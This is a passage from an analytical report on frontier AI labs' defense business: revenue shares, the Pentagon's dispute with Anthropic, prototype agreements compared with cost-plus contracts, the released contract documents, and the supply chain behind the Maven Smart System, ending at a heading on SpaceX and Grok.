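A threat can work without an order, and Rozenshtein suspects that the legal uncertainty may have been the point. Anthropic, the target, refused anyway, sued, and won one of its two cases. It is hard to say whether the threat influenced other labs. OpenAI signed a classified deal hours after the break, but several labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth's ultimatum, and xAI had done so for classified work too.

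To direct a lab, the government must also know what it wants the lab to do. Soon after the June order, David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that he expected Anthropic and the administration to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. He called the approach reactive and thought it could make other labs hesitate to release models and push foreign customers toward suppliers in their own countries. The government would have real power over the labs, but its use of that power would look more like a series of sudden interventions than a policy.

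Ownership would give the government steadier control. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the leading AI companies. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, opposes the idea, while Trump has hinted that he likes it, according to Fortune (2026). But The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government might own half of a company and still leave its managers alone, and it can take a product off the market without owning any shares.

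### Where the forecasts disagree

Ten questions separate the three forecasts. Few of the writers have answered all ten, so many of the predictions below extend their reasoning. Some answers would rule out one forecast without deciding between the others. For example, a small defense share of revenue would count against Dubach's forecast but fit the other two, which differ most over what happens when a lab refuses.

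| Question | Prime contractor | Commercial supplier | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much revenue comes from defense? | A large and growing share | A small share, even if the dollar amount grows | Possibly very little, with no loss of government influence |
| What kind of contracts do labs sign? | Long development contracts, eventually cost-plus | Short agreements at set prices for an existing product | Any kind, with the key terms set under pressure |
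| Who leads a program? | The lab, which answers for the whole system | An integrator or cloud company, with the lab supplying a model | Whichever firm the government favors, and it can have a lab removed |
| Does the military get its own models? | Yes, increasingly separate from the civilian ones | Mostly the commercial model with small changes | Yes, if officials demand changes |
| Who decides how the military uses a model? | The military, as with a missile | Both sides bargain, and a lab can walk away | The military, and a lab that refuses suffers for it |
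| How far do security and export rules reach? | Through most of the company | Mainly into a small cleared unit | Into the civilian business as well |
| What happens to safety research? | More of it becomes classified | Labs publish what suits them commercially | Officials can stop publication, even of civilian work |
| Does military testing change the models? | Yes, because labs build to pass it | Little, because civilian customers matter more | Yes, if the government makes tests a condition of release |
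| Does defense work protect labs from regulation? | Yes, because the Pentagon needs them healthy | Not much | Only while they cooperate |
| Do open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the labs' position? | Little, once the Pentagon is locked in | Yes, because the Pentagon can switch | They give officials another way to put pressure on a lab |

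## How much of the labs' revenue comes from defense

Anthropic's contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. The other labs disclose less, but nothing they have published suggests that any of them earns a large share of its revenue by selling models to the military. By comparison, Lockheed Martin made 73 percent of its 2024 sales to the US government, according to its annual report, and the Pentagon alone accounted for 65 percent of total sales.

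| Company | Period | Share of revenue from the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2024 | 73% |
| Palantir | 2024 | About 42% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 2025 | 20.9% |
| Anthropic | 2026 prospectus | Under 1% |
| OpenAI | – | No published figure found |
| Google (Alphabet) | – | Not reported separately |

These shares include civilian agencies such as NASA, so the military shares are lower. Palantir also sells to foreign governments, which brought its total government share to 55 percent in 2024.

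SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the only owner of a frontier lab whose accounts show heavy government business. Its 2025 revenue was roughly $18.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*. The government provided 20.9 percent of that, or about $3.9 billion, down from a 25.2 percent share two years earlier. Most of the government work that SpaceX describes is rocket launches and satellites, where it is already a prime contractor. The accounts also include xAI and the social network X, and Washington Technology thinks the government share would probably be higher without them. Because the accounts don't show what agencies pay for Grok, the 20.9 percent is weak evidence about the business of selling AI models. The government work may still affect how xAI behaves, because a quarrel with the Pentagon over Grok could put the launch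 contracts at risk.

Anthropic's figure comes from a prospectus that Reuters saw before the company filed publicly for its stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It covers contracts with government agencies and may leave out some of the Claude use that agencies pay for through companies such as Palantir. Even adding a generous estimate of that use would not make the Pentagon a dominant customer. No single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together accounted for about 25 percent, according to the research firm Sacra.

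SpaceX and Anthropic also gave investors different warnings about the government. SpaceX called good relations with federal agencies critical to its business and warned that it could lose existing work and new opportunities if those relations worsened. Anthropic was more worried about how the government's attitude would affect its commercial customers and partners.

### What a $200 million award is worth

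The Pentagon's July 2025 award to Anthropic was for up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $47 billion by May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The award would be at most about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

That percentage has shrunk quickly because the rest of the business has grown. Anthropic's annual revenue was $14 billion in February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), so the award's $100 million would have been about 0.7 percent of it. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports, from the company's amended filing, that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and $100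 million would be about 0.15 percent of it.

Annualized revenue makes a fast-growing company look bigger than its past revenue does. In March 2026, a few weeks after the $14 billion figure appeared, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the company had earned just over $5 billion in its whole commercial history. The Pentagon award was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company won it than it is now, but it was still small for a company that was raising tens of billions from investors.

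The $200 million is also a ceiling, the most that the Pentagon may spend under the agreement. The government commits money by obligating it, which creates a legal duty to pay, and it can do this in small installments or stop well short of the ceiling. According to the Pentagon's June 2025 contract notice, OpenAI's agreement had a $200 million ceiling and began with an obligation of about $2 million, or 1 percent. The Pentagon may have added much more later, but a reader can't tell from a headline about a "$200 million contract".

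A lab can also earn more from the military than the ceiling on one agreement. In court declarations in March, Anthropic executives put the company's recurring Pentagon revenue at over $150 million and its expected revenue from the whole public sector at over $500 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The Pentagon figure is higher than the July award could have paid in a year, probably because the military was also using Claude through other companies' platforms, as it had since March 2025. The Pentagon revenue is about 0.2 percent of $68 billion and the public-sector revenue about 0.7 percent, which roughly matches the prospectus.

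Less is known about OpenAI and Google, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its government revenue and Alphabet, Google's parent, doesn't report government sales separately. Alphabet's revenue was $350 billion in 2024, so $100 million a year would have been about 0.03 percent of it. Google's cloud business sells the government many things besides AI models, so its government sales are weak evidence of demand for Gemini.

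### Losing the Pentagon and losing everyone else

In his declaration to the court, Rao gave the most detailed estimate so far of what a lab loses in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes the declaration at length. The loss depended on how Anthropic's customers interpreted the ban.

Rao's team estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be at risk if customers thought the restriction covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Some customers might instead conclude that doing any business with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts. Defense contractors were the most likely to think so, and Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose 50–100 percent of its revenue from them and other customers who depended on Pentagon money. His team also estimated how likely each kind of customer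 was to take the broadest view, and concluded that the company's total loss in 2026 could be "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic could lose several times as much revenue from customers frightened by Hegseth's ban as from Pentagon work itself. The ban's wording was so sweeping that it was easy to read broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* describes the measures as an attempt to cut off sales to many other firms as well as to the government.

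More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Rao was trying to persuade a judge to stop the government, so he had a reason to emphasize large losses. The court also blocked the measures on March 26, less than a month after they began, so nobody saw their full effect. Anthropic's quarterly revenue in the summer was larger than its annualized revenue had been in February, and it later raised $65 billion in one funding round, more than it had raised in total through the end of 2025. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, and Rao was estimating that difference. But a lab evidently can lose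 the Pentagon's favor and keep growing, at least when a court intervenes quickly.

Anthropic still warns investors in its S-1 filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them, or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company also says the February measures could cause "material revenue losses". Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence than the calls from customers.

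### OpenAI's free and half-price offers

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped charging for its government licenses, which normally cost $15 per user per month. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, federal bodies also pay half price for usage from October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) extends the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, with no minimum commitment. Every verified government body can also get one of the company's cyber-defense products at half price.

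More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under earlier agreements. At the normal fee, a million licenses would bring in $180 million a year, roughly the maximum value of OpenAI's first Pentagon award. OpenAI may be giving up less than that, because many of those employees might never have had a license at full price.

A company that needed the government's money this year would be unlikely to offer the discount OpenAI did. The discount looks much more like the way software companies win large groups of customers, by letting people get used to a product and then charging for it. The deal lasts 27 months, and by the end agencies may have built a lot of their work around ChatGPT. That would make the agencies dependent on OpenAI, but Dubach's forecast also requires OpenAI to depend on the agencies.

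### Whether small sums can create dependence

A lab could depend on the Pentagon for things that don't appear as revenue. A defense contract might reassure banks and other cautious customers that a model is secure. Good relations with Washington might help a lab get electricity, building permits and chips. A small contract could also lead to a much larger one.

Anthropic's case gives the argument about reputation some support. Rao said that Anthropic had spent over $10 billion on training and running models and still relied on investors to pay for more. He feared a spiral in which investors avoid a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid a company that is struggling to raise money. A lab in that position has to care what the Pentagon says about it, even if the Pentagon buys little from it. Investors can decline to put in more money, but they have limited power to make Anthropic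 give in. Its founders will control 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote on most matters after the listing, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The argument about computing power is stronger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments when it amended its filing in November. A full $200 million award would cover about 0.02 percent of that, so the Pentagon's payments have no practical effect on whether Anthropic can afford its computers. Anthropic is more vulnerable through its suppliers. Besides Nvidia, they include Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which also sell to the Pentagon, and the government could try to make them choose between the two customers.

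Both are real forms of dependence, but they come from the government's influence over third parties, so they fit the state-direction forecast better than the prime-contractor one.

The same accounts also weaken Dubach's argument that labs need the Pentagon because they lose so much money. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing, it had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue. Operating results leave out some of the cash a company spends on equipment, and the compute commitments would be a serious risk if sales fell. For now, though, Anthropic's income from civilian customers roughly covers its operating costs.

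### How large the defense market would have to become

Today's small contracts could still lead to a huge budget line. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, according to Dubach. If one lab with $68 billion of commercial revenue received all of it, leaving nothing for drones or any other company, government work would make up about 16 percent of that lab's revenue, still below SpaceX's share. If four such labs split the money equally, each would get about 5 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon.

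It is also possible to work backwards from the companies in the table. A lab with $68 billion of commercial sales would need the following amounts from the government each year to match them:

| To match the government share of | Government revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| SpaceX (20.9%) | $18 billion |
| Palantir (about 42%) | $49 billion |
| Lockheed Martin (73%) | $184 billion |

The first amount is conceivable because it is a little under 2 percent of a $1 trillion defense budget, and the Pentagon can pay for AI from its intelligence, cyber and ordinary software budgets as well as from the lines labeled AI. A war or a sudden advance by China could also raise spending quickly. The last amount would give a single lab close to a fifth of the defense budget, which is very hard to imagine when that budget must also pay for soldiers, ships and aircraft.

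A lab could reach the same percentages with far less government money if its civilian sales collapsed. If it won a quarter of the $13.4 billion, it would reach SpaceX's share once its commercial revenue fell from $68 billion to about $13 billion. A price war or a rival with a much better model could cause such a fall, which would be especially dangerous for Anthropic because of its commitments to buy computing power. A smaller lab could reach that share sooner because it would have less commercial revenue to lose.

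## The contracts: prototype agreements compared with cost-plus contracts

The Pentagon made its 2025 awards to the labs as other transaction agreements (OTs), which are contracts for research, prototypes or follow-on production that are exempt from most federal procurement rules. The prime-contractor forecast implies that the labs will eventually move to cost-plus contracts. An OT could in principle also be cost-plus, repaying a company's costs and adding a fee, because "OT" refers to the rules that govern a deal and "cost-plus" to how its price is set. But the labs' OTs are for fixed amounts, and in practice a fixed-amount OT is very different from a traditional weapons contract.

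### How a prototype agreement works

The Pentagon's power to sign these agreements comes from section 4022 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. As the section stood after amendments in December 2024, a deal goes through roughly these steps:

1. An official picks a project that counts as a prototype. The definition is broad, and includes a pilot or a new military application of commercial technology. A lab doesn't have to invent anything, since trying an existing model on intelligence reports could qualify.
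2. The official checks who is taking part. It is enough for one "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution to play a significant role. A project also qualifies if every significant participant is a small business or nontraditional contractor, if non-federal money covers at least a third of the cost, or if a senior official finds exceptional circumstances.
3. The Pentagon holds a competition as far as practicable, then negotiates terms with the companies it picks.
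4. Large deals need approval from higher up. Above $100 million, the head of the buying organization must find in writing that an OT is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find it essential to critical national security objectives and give Congress's defense committees 30 days' notice.
5. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition, as long as it chose the company competitively the first time. It can do so even if the original invitation never mentioned production.

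Roughly, a company counts as "nontraditional," whatever its size or age, if it hasn't done defense work in the past year that was subject to the full cost accounting standards. These standards govern how a contractor divides its costs among its contracts. Sales of commercial products are exempt, so a lab could sell the military a great deal of ordinary software and stay nontraditional. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a public record of OpenAI's award, lists the company as both a large business and a nontraditional participant.

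Under an OT, a lab escapes three sets of rules that shape the ordinary defense business:

- **Cost accounting standards.** The lab doesn't have to reorganize its books around government contracts.
- **Certified pricing data.** On many large contracts without competition or a commercial price, a company must show the government its cost figures and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they turn out to be wrong, the government can demand a lower price.
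- **Standard data rights.** Under ordinary defense contracts, the government's rights to technical data and software depend largely on who paid to develop them. If the government paid for everything, it can generally pass them to another company. Under an OT, companies can negotiate intellectual property and data rights, as Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) explains.

Data rights probably matter most to a lab, because its model weights are the most valuable thing it has and anyone who obtains them can copy them.

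### How a cost-plus contract works

Under a cost-plus contract, the government and the company agree on an estimated cost and a fee. The company then bills the government for costs that are "allowable, allocable, and reasonable", a standard phrase quoted in Blank Rome's *Is This the End of Cost-Type Contracting?* Lobbying and entertainment, for example, aren't allowable. Government auditors check the bills, so the company needs records of the hours each engineer spent on each contract. In the most common version, cost-plus-fixed-fee, the law generally caps the fee at 10 percent of the estimated cost, or 15 percent for research and development.

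Suppose a company estimates that a system will cost $100 million to build and the Pentagon agrees to an $8 million fixed fee. The alternative is a fixed price of $108 million for the same system. The results depend on what the work turns out to cost:

| Actual cost | Cost-plus-fixed-fee: government pays | Cost-plus-fixed-fee: company earns | Fixed price: government pays | Fixed price: company earns |
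|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $98 million | $8 million | $108 million | $18 million |
| $100 million | $108 million | $8 million | $108 million | $8 million |
| $130 million | $138 million | $8 million | $108 million | A loss of $22 million |

If the cost rises to $130 million, the government still pays $108 million under the fixed price, and the company must cover the other $22 million. Under cost-plus-fixed-fee, the government pays $138 million. The fee doesn't grow with the cost, so the company doesn't gain directly from overspending or lose by it. The Pentagon can refuse to pay costs above the original estimate, but the company can then stop work and leave the system unfinished.

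Primes work under both cost-plus and fixed-price contracts. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards to three of the labs, a $172 million cost-plus-fixed-fee order to BAE Systems for systems engineering through 2030, and a $58 million firm-fixed-price contract to Lockheed Martin. The labs' fixed-amount agreements are therefore only weak evidence that they aren't becoming primes. A large cost-plus contract would be stronger evidence that a lab was becoming one.

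### Pricing a model that already exists

A fixed price suits a model that a lab has already trained for civilian customers. Under a cost-plus contract, the lab and the auditors would have to decide how much of the original training bill to charge to the Pentagon. If they charged none of it, the lab would recover the cost of some servers and engineers, plus a few percent profit, for access to its main product. If they charged a share, they could argue for years about its size. A fixed price or an ordinary license avoids this question and lets the Pentagon compare what it pays with what civilian customers pay.

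Cost-plus contracts make more sense when the military is the only buyer and nobody can predict the cost. A training run on classified data could meet both conditions. The run might fail or produce an inadequate model, and the lab would have to repeat part of it. A lab that quoted $108 million for a run that might cost $130 million would risk losing nearly three times its expected profit, so it would probably ask for a much higher price or want the government to bear the risk.

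A lab might still turn down cost-plus terms for such a run. If the military paid for the training under the ordinary rules, it would have a strong claim to the results and might give the weights to a rival to run or improve. The lab could avoid this by negotiating the rights to the results in an OT that also reimbursed its costs. It would then have a prime's protection from overruns without a prime's obligations on data, which sounds like a good deal for the lab at the government's expense.

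Cost-plus contracts have recently become harder to use. *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on April 30, made fixed-price contracts the default across the government. Contracting officers must now justify any other kind in writing. At the War Department, contracts above $100 million that don't have a fixed price also need approval from the secretary or a political appointee he chooses. Research and development is exempt from that approval, so a lab could still train a model for the military on cost-plus terms with an ordinary written justification.

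The new policy may not last. Fox Rothschild's *History Doesn't Repeat Itself, But It Often Rhymes* (2026) points out that Congress put a nearly identical preference for fixed prices into the defense act for fiscal 2017, and that the Pentagon reversed course in 2022.

### The 2025 awards

OpenAI received its agreement in June 2025. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced all four awards together and described its approach as "commercial-first". The contract notices for Anthropic, Google and xAI (which signed through a company called AIQ Phase LLC) have almost the same wording as OpenAI's. Each company was to develop prototypes for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" uses, meaning the department's office work.

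The companies described the work differently. OpenAI wrote in June about improving health care for service members and their families, making sense of purchasing data, and cyber defense. Anthropic said it would build working prototypes and fine-tune them on the Pentagon's own data. Both announcements are consistent with the contract notices, but OpenAI's gave little indication that the agreement also covered warfighting.

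Public records show very little money obligated under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. By the end of March 2026, according to HigherGov, the Pentagon had added only a dollar to the roughly $2 million it first obligated, although it had extended the end date by a year to June 2027. Under a second agreement, which attracted much less attention, U.S. Cyber Command awarded OpenAI $3.5 million in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and obligated all of it, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. These records can lag behind events and may omit classified spending.

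### What the released documents show

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an account of more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government had heavily redacted many of them. The article describes four agreements that involve much more than access to a chatbot.

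All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. The labs provide their best language models and tell the Pentagon how those models perform and where they think the technology is going. In return, they may receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI, on which they also comment. Google agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings, and to run seminars on responsible AI.

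Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were also to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. The agreements include "risk forecasting", in which the labs predict the dangers their next models might bring so that the military isn't caught by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer now at the AI Now Institute, calls this a conflict of interest.

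Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents appear to be the first to set out the extent of the collaboration explicitly. She thinks they cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The documents support her view that the relationship is close. A company that helps write its customer's AI strategy, and sees the customer's plans before they are public, has influence that a laptop maker doesn't. This influence is a form of the political entanglement that marks a prime. But most of the unredacted work is advice, teaching and experiments, much of which a consulting firm could do. The published passages don't make any lab responsible for delivering a complete military system.

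The redactions limit that conclusion. As the project continued, the Pentagon added deliverables and redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These could be small software features or large custom systems. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a disputed document that asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was only a draft.

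### Engineers placed with military commands

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their agreement at least twice in February 2026. On February 6 they signed a document accepting an expanded version. On February 27, the day of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, they signed an amendment letting the military use OpenAI's services across its classified networks. The Pentagon therefore seems to have moved from an experiment to a classified deployment by amending a prototype agreement, without a separate competition or a production contract.

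Under the February 27 amendment, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help government staff set up and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region such as the Middle East. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), these engineers will hold security clearances, and cleared safety researchers will also be involved. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

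Weapons makers have long sent technicians to military bases to keep their equipment working. Software companies also place engineers with their customers, and Palantir built much of its business that way. If a lab did the same, the military could come to depend on its engineers more than on its model. A command can replace one model with another fairly quickly, as the military's move away from Claude suggests. It is harder to replace an engineer who has spent a year learning how a headquarters plans its operations, especially if the government's own staff never learned to do the job, a problem Fort Eustis had with its laundry and kitchens.

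Embedded engineers could also move the labs closer to cost-based pricing. A lab can sell a license at a fixed price, but nobody knows in advance how many hours of an engineer's time a command will need, and the government often buys that kind of help by the hour. The amendment's unredacted text doesn't show how the Pentagon pays for the engineers. Supplying engineers to help military staff use a system also doesn't make OpenAI responsible for whether the whole system works.

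### Oversight, and the rules that OTs avoid

Critics say OTs let the Pentagon spend public money with too little scrutiny. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that rules and oversight throughout buying, training and deployment can determine whether an AI program succeeds. It also argues that the Biden administration's AI rules were inadequate even before Trump returned to office.

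Part of the complaint is correct. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, may have the least access to the records of companies that are new to government work. Agreements that pay more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records. But under the U.S. Code, this requirement doesn't apply if the company has signed no other agreement in the previous year that gives the government audit access. If the company's only recent government deals were OTs or similar agreements, GAO can see only the kinds of records that those deals made available. An official can also waive GAO's access in the public interest after notifying Congress.

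Reduced cost auditing matters less when the price is fixed, because the lab pays for any overrun. The Pentagon doesn't routinely publish the full text of OTs or ordinary contracts, so OTs aren't uniquely secret. The bigger weakness is at the production stage, where the Pentagon can award a deal without competition and, if it uses another OT, without certified cost data. Officials can check the price of a standard model against its commercial price. If the lab has built a military version with no civilian buyers, they have no rival bid or market price for comparison.

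Defenders of OTs reply that the ordinary rules drive commercial companies away. The most direct evidence comes from *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023). Bowne, a military officer and lawyer, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies of different sizes, then interviewed some of them about their reasons. The companies wanted quick awards and flexible contracts that they could negotiate and revise as the work went on. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations with no equivalent in the commercial market. Bowne concludes that procurement law and practice are among the biggest obstacles to working with the Pentagon, and recommends that Congress let it use OTs more widely.

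But Bowne also found that the companies considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite the obstacles. This weakens the claim that the rules drive them away, or at least suggests that many would put up with some of them. He finished the work in February 2023, before the frontier labs had much military business, and executives' stated preferences don't reliably predict which contracts they would refuse. Employee objections can deter companies as well as paperwork. Google gave up Project Maven because its employees objected, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) warns that other AI developers could have trouble with staff who joined to build AI, not to take part in defense procurement.

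Congress has accepted much of the case for lighter rules. The defense act for fiscal 2026 made ordinary contracts more like OTs in several ways:

- Companies have to provide certified pricing data only on contracts above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, for deals signed after June 30, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.
- The threshold for full cost accounting standards rises from $50 million to $100 million, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports. A lower trigger, for any coverage at all, rises to $35 million.
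- Contracting officers must put commercial products first and do market research to justify buying any other way, according to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*.
- A company that wins an open competition for a commercial product can get the follow-on production contract without competing again. The Pentagon can write that contract as an OT.

A lab can therefore do more business with the Pentagon than before without adopting a prime contractor's accounting practices, and the compliance burden is less likely to push it to become a specialist defense firm. The changes also extend the weakness in follow-on awards to more of the Pentagon's purchases.

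The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a proposal to make contractors justify any restrictions they place on technical data. The usual legal definition of technical data excludes computer software, so a lab could argue that the rule would cover its manuals but not its model weights.

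## Who leads a program: the lab, the integrator or the cloud company

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented military system that includes a frontier model. It gathers intelligence onto one map, from which officers can plan strikes. Palantir leads the software work, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the company Maven's prime software integrator. Until 2026 Maven's language model was Claude, which Anthropic supplied as one component of Palantir's product.

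### One request through Maven

Suppose an officer at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wants to know whether some trucks in a drone video are carrying missiles. The request would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Sensor data.** The drone sends its video to Maven. A computer-vision model, which is separate from the language model, finds the trucks and puts a yellow box around them. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, and has added more since.
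2. **Integrator's software.** Palantir's software places the trucks on a map, along with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. The officer types a question, and a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) passes it to a language model with the relevant documents.
3. **Cloud host.** The language model runs on servers in a data center that the government has approved for classified work.
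4. **Model.** The model answers in ordinary language. It might look for a pattern in thousands of earlier detections, or suggest what the enemy intends and how to respond.
5. **Officer.** The officer checks the labels and the answer, then compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach the trucks by time, distance and fuel. If the officer orders a strike, that also happens in Maven.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than a free-roaming agent, and wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Palantir's software was therefore much closer to the weapons than Anthropic's model was.

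The following table shows who was responsible for each layer while Claude was the model. The Pentagon hasn't published most of the contracts, so some entries on data access and responsibility are inferences from each party's role.

| Layer | Supplier | Supplier's contract | Who sees the data | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Mostly military and intelligence agencies | Usually none, since the government runs the sensors | Cleared analysts | The agency that keeps the records |
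| Integrator's software | Palantir | Directly with the Pentagon | Military users, and cleared Palantir staff when support work requires it | Palantir, if the software doesn't work |
| Cloud host | Amazon | Unclear whether through Palantir or directly | Amazon runs the servers but has no need to read the contents | Amazon, for outages and security failures |
| Model | Anthropic | Through Palantir for Maven, plus a direct Pentagon agreement from July 2025 | Anthropic can't see the prompts or answers | Anthropic, if the model doesn't perform as promised |
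| Decision | The officer | None | Whatever the officer's clearance allows | The chain of command |

In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalls going to Defense Secretary Hegseth in alarm because the department had no other supplier. So Anthropic knew less than Palantir about how the military was using Claude, even though the Pentagon couldn't quickly replace it.

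### Who answers when a strike goes wrong

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. It killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Senior officials said the military was using Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose the weapons.

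A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the school strike in Iran and traced the mistake to outdated target records at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems didn't share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Human reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the whole area was a military target.

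According to these findings, the failure was in the first layer of the table, where neither Palantir nor Anthropic was in charge. But an integrator's main job is to bring scattered information together, so a failure described as "the systems didn't share information" is close to Palantir's responsibilities. How far Palantir was responsible depends largely on whether the analyst's note was in a system that Maven was supposed to include.

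Palantir's responsibility is also narrower than Raytheon's was for the Sparrow missile. Palantir has to deliver software that works, while the military supplies most of the data and decides what to strike. So even the company leading the program only partly meets the first mark of a prime, and the lab meets much less of it.

### How the labs came in through other companies

Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced their partnership in November 2024. Palantir had military customers who already used its software, Amazon had data centers the government had approved for Secret data, and Anthropic had the model. AI Productivity, a software site, says those data centers host Claude. The partnership made Anthropic the first frontier lab on classified networks, and Anthropic did not have to build its own sales operation or secure cloud. The companies said the work would involve processing large amounts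 of data, spotting patterns and reviewing documents, and that officials would still make the decisions.

Anthropic signed an agreement directly with the Pentagon in July 2025, but Claude still reached Maven through an integrator, Palantir, on its AIP platform. The direct agreement did not protect Anthropic's work through Palantir when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. The designation required every Pentagon vendor, including Palantir, to remove Claude from the products it used in Pentagon work.

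OpenAI partnered with Anduril in December 2024 on a more specific job, improving Anduril's ability to defend troops against drones. Anduril makes sensors, interceptors and the software that connects them. The two companies planned to train models on Anduril's records of drone threats and use them to help operators detect, assess and respond to attacks in real time. They presented the work as defensive. Because operators may have only seconds to react to a drone, a language model was probably better suited to interpreting reports for them than to aiming weapons.

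Anduril had an even stronger position relative to its partner, OpenAI, than Palantir had relative to its own, because Anduril supplied the hardware as well as the software and data. Little is public about what the partnership has delivered. OpenAI has since made its own agreements with the Pentagon, so it no longer needs Anduril to reach the military, though it would still need Anduril or a similar company to contribute to a counter-drone weapon.

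Google had a chance at a larger role through Project Maven, but it withdrew in 2018 and Palantir soon took its place. Google now has both a cloud business and a frontier model, so it could supply two of the layers in the table. Even without a larger role, a cloud company is in a comfortable position because it can charge for computing no matter which model the customer prefers. But hosting a system is very different from being responsible for what it does, and Amazon and Google show little sign of trying to take over Palantir's role in Maven.

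### SpaceX and Grok

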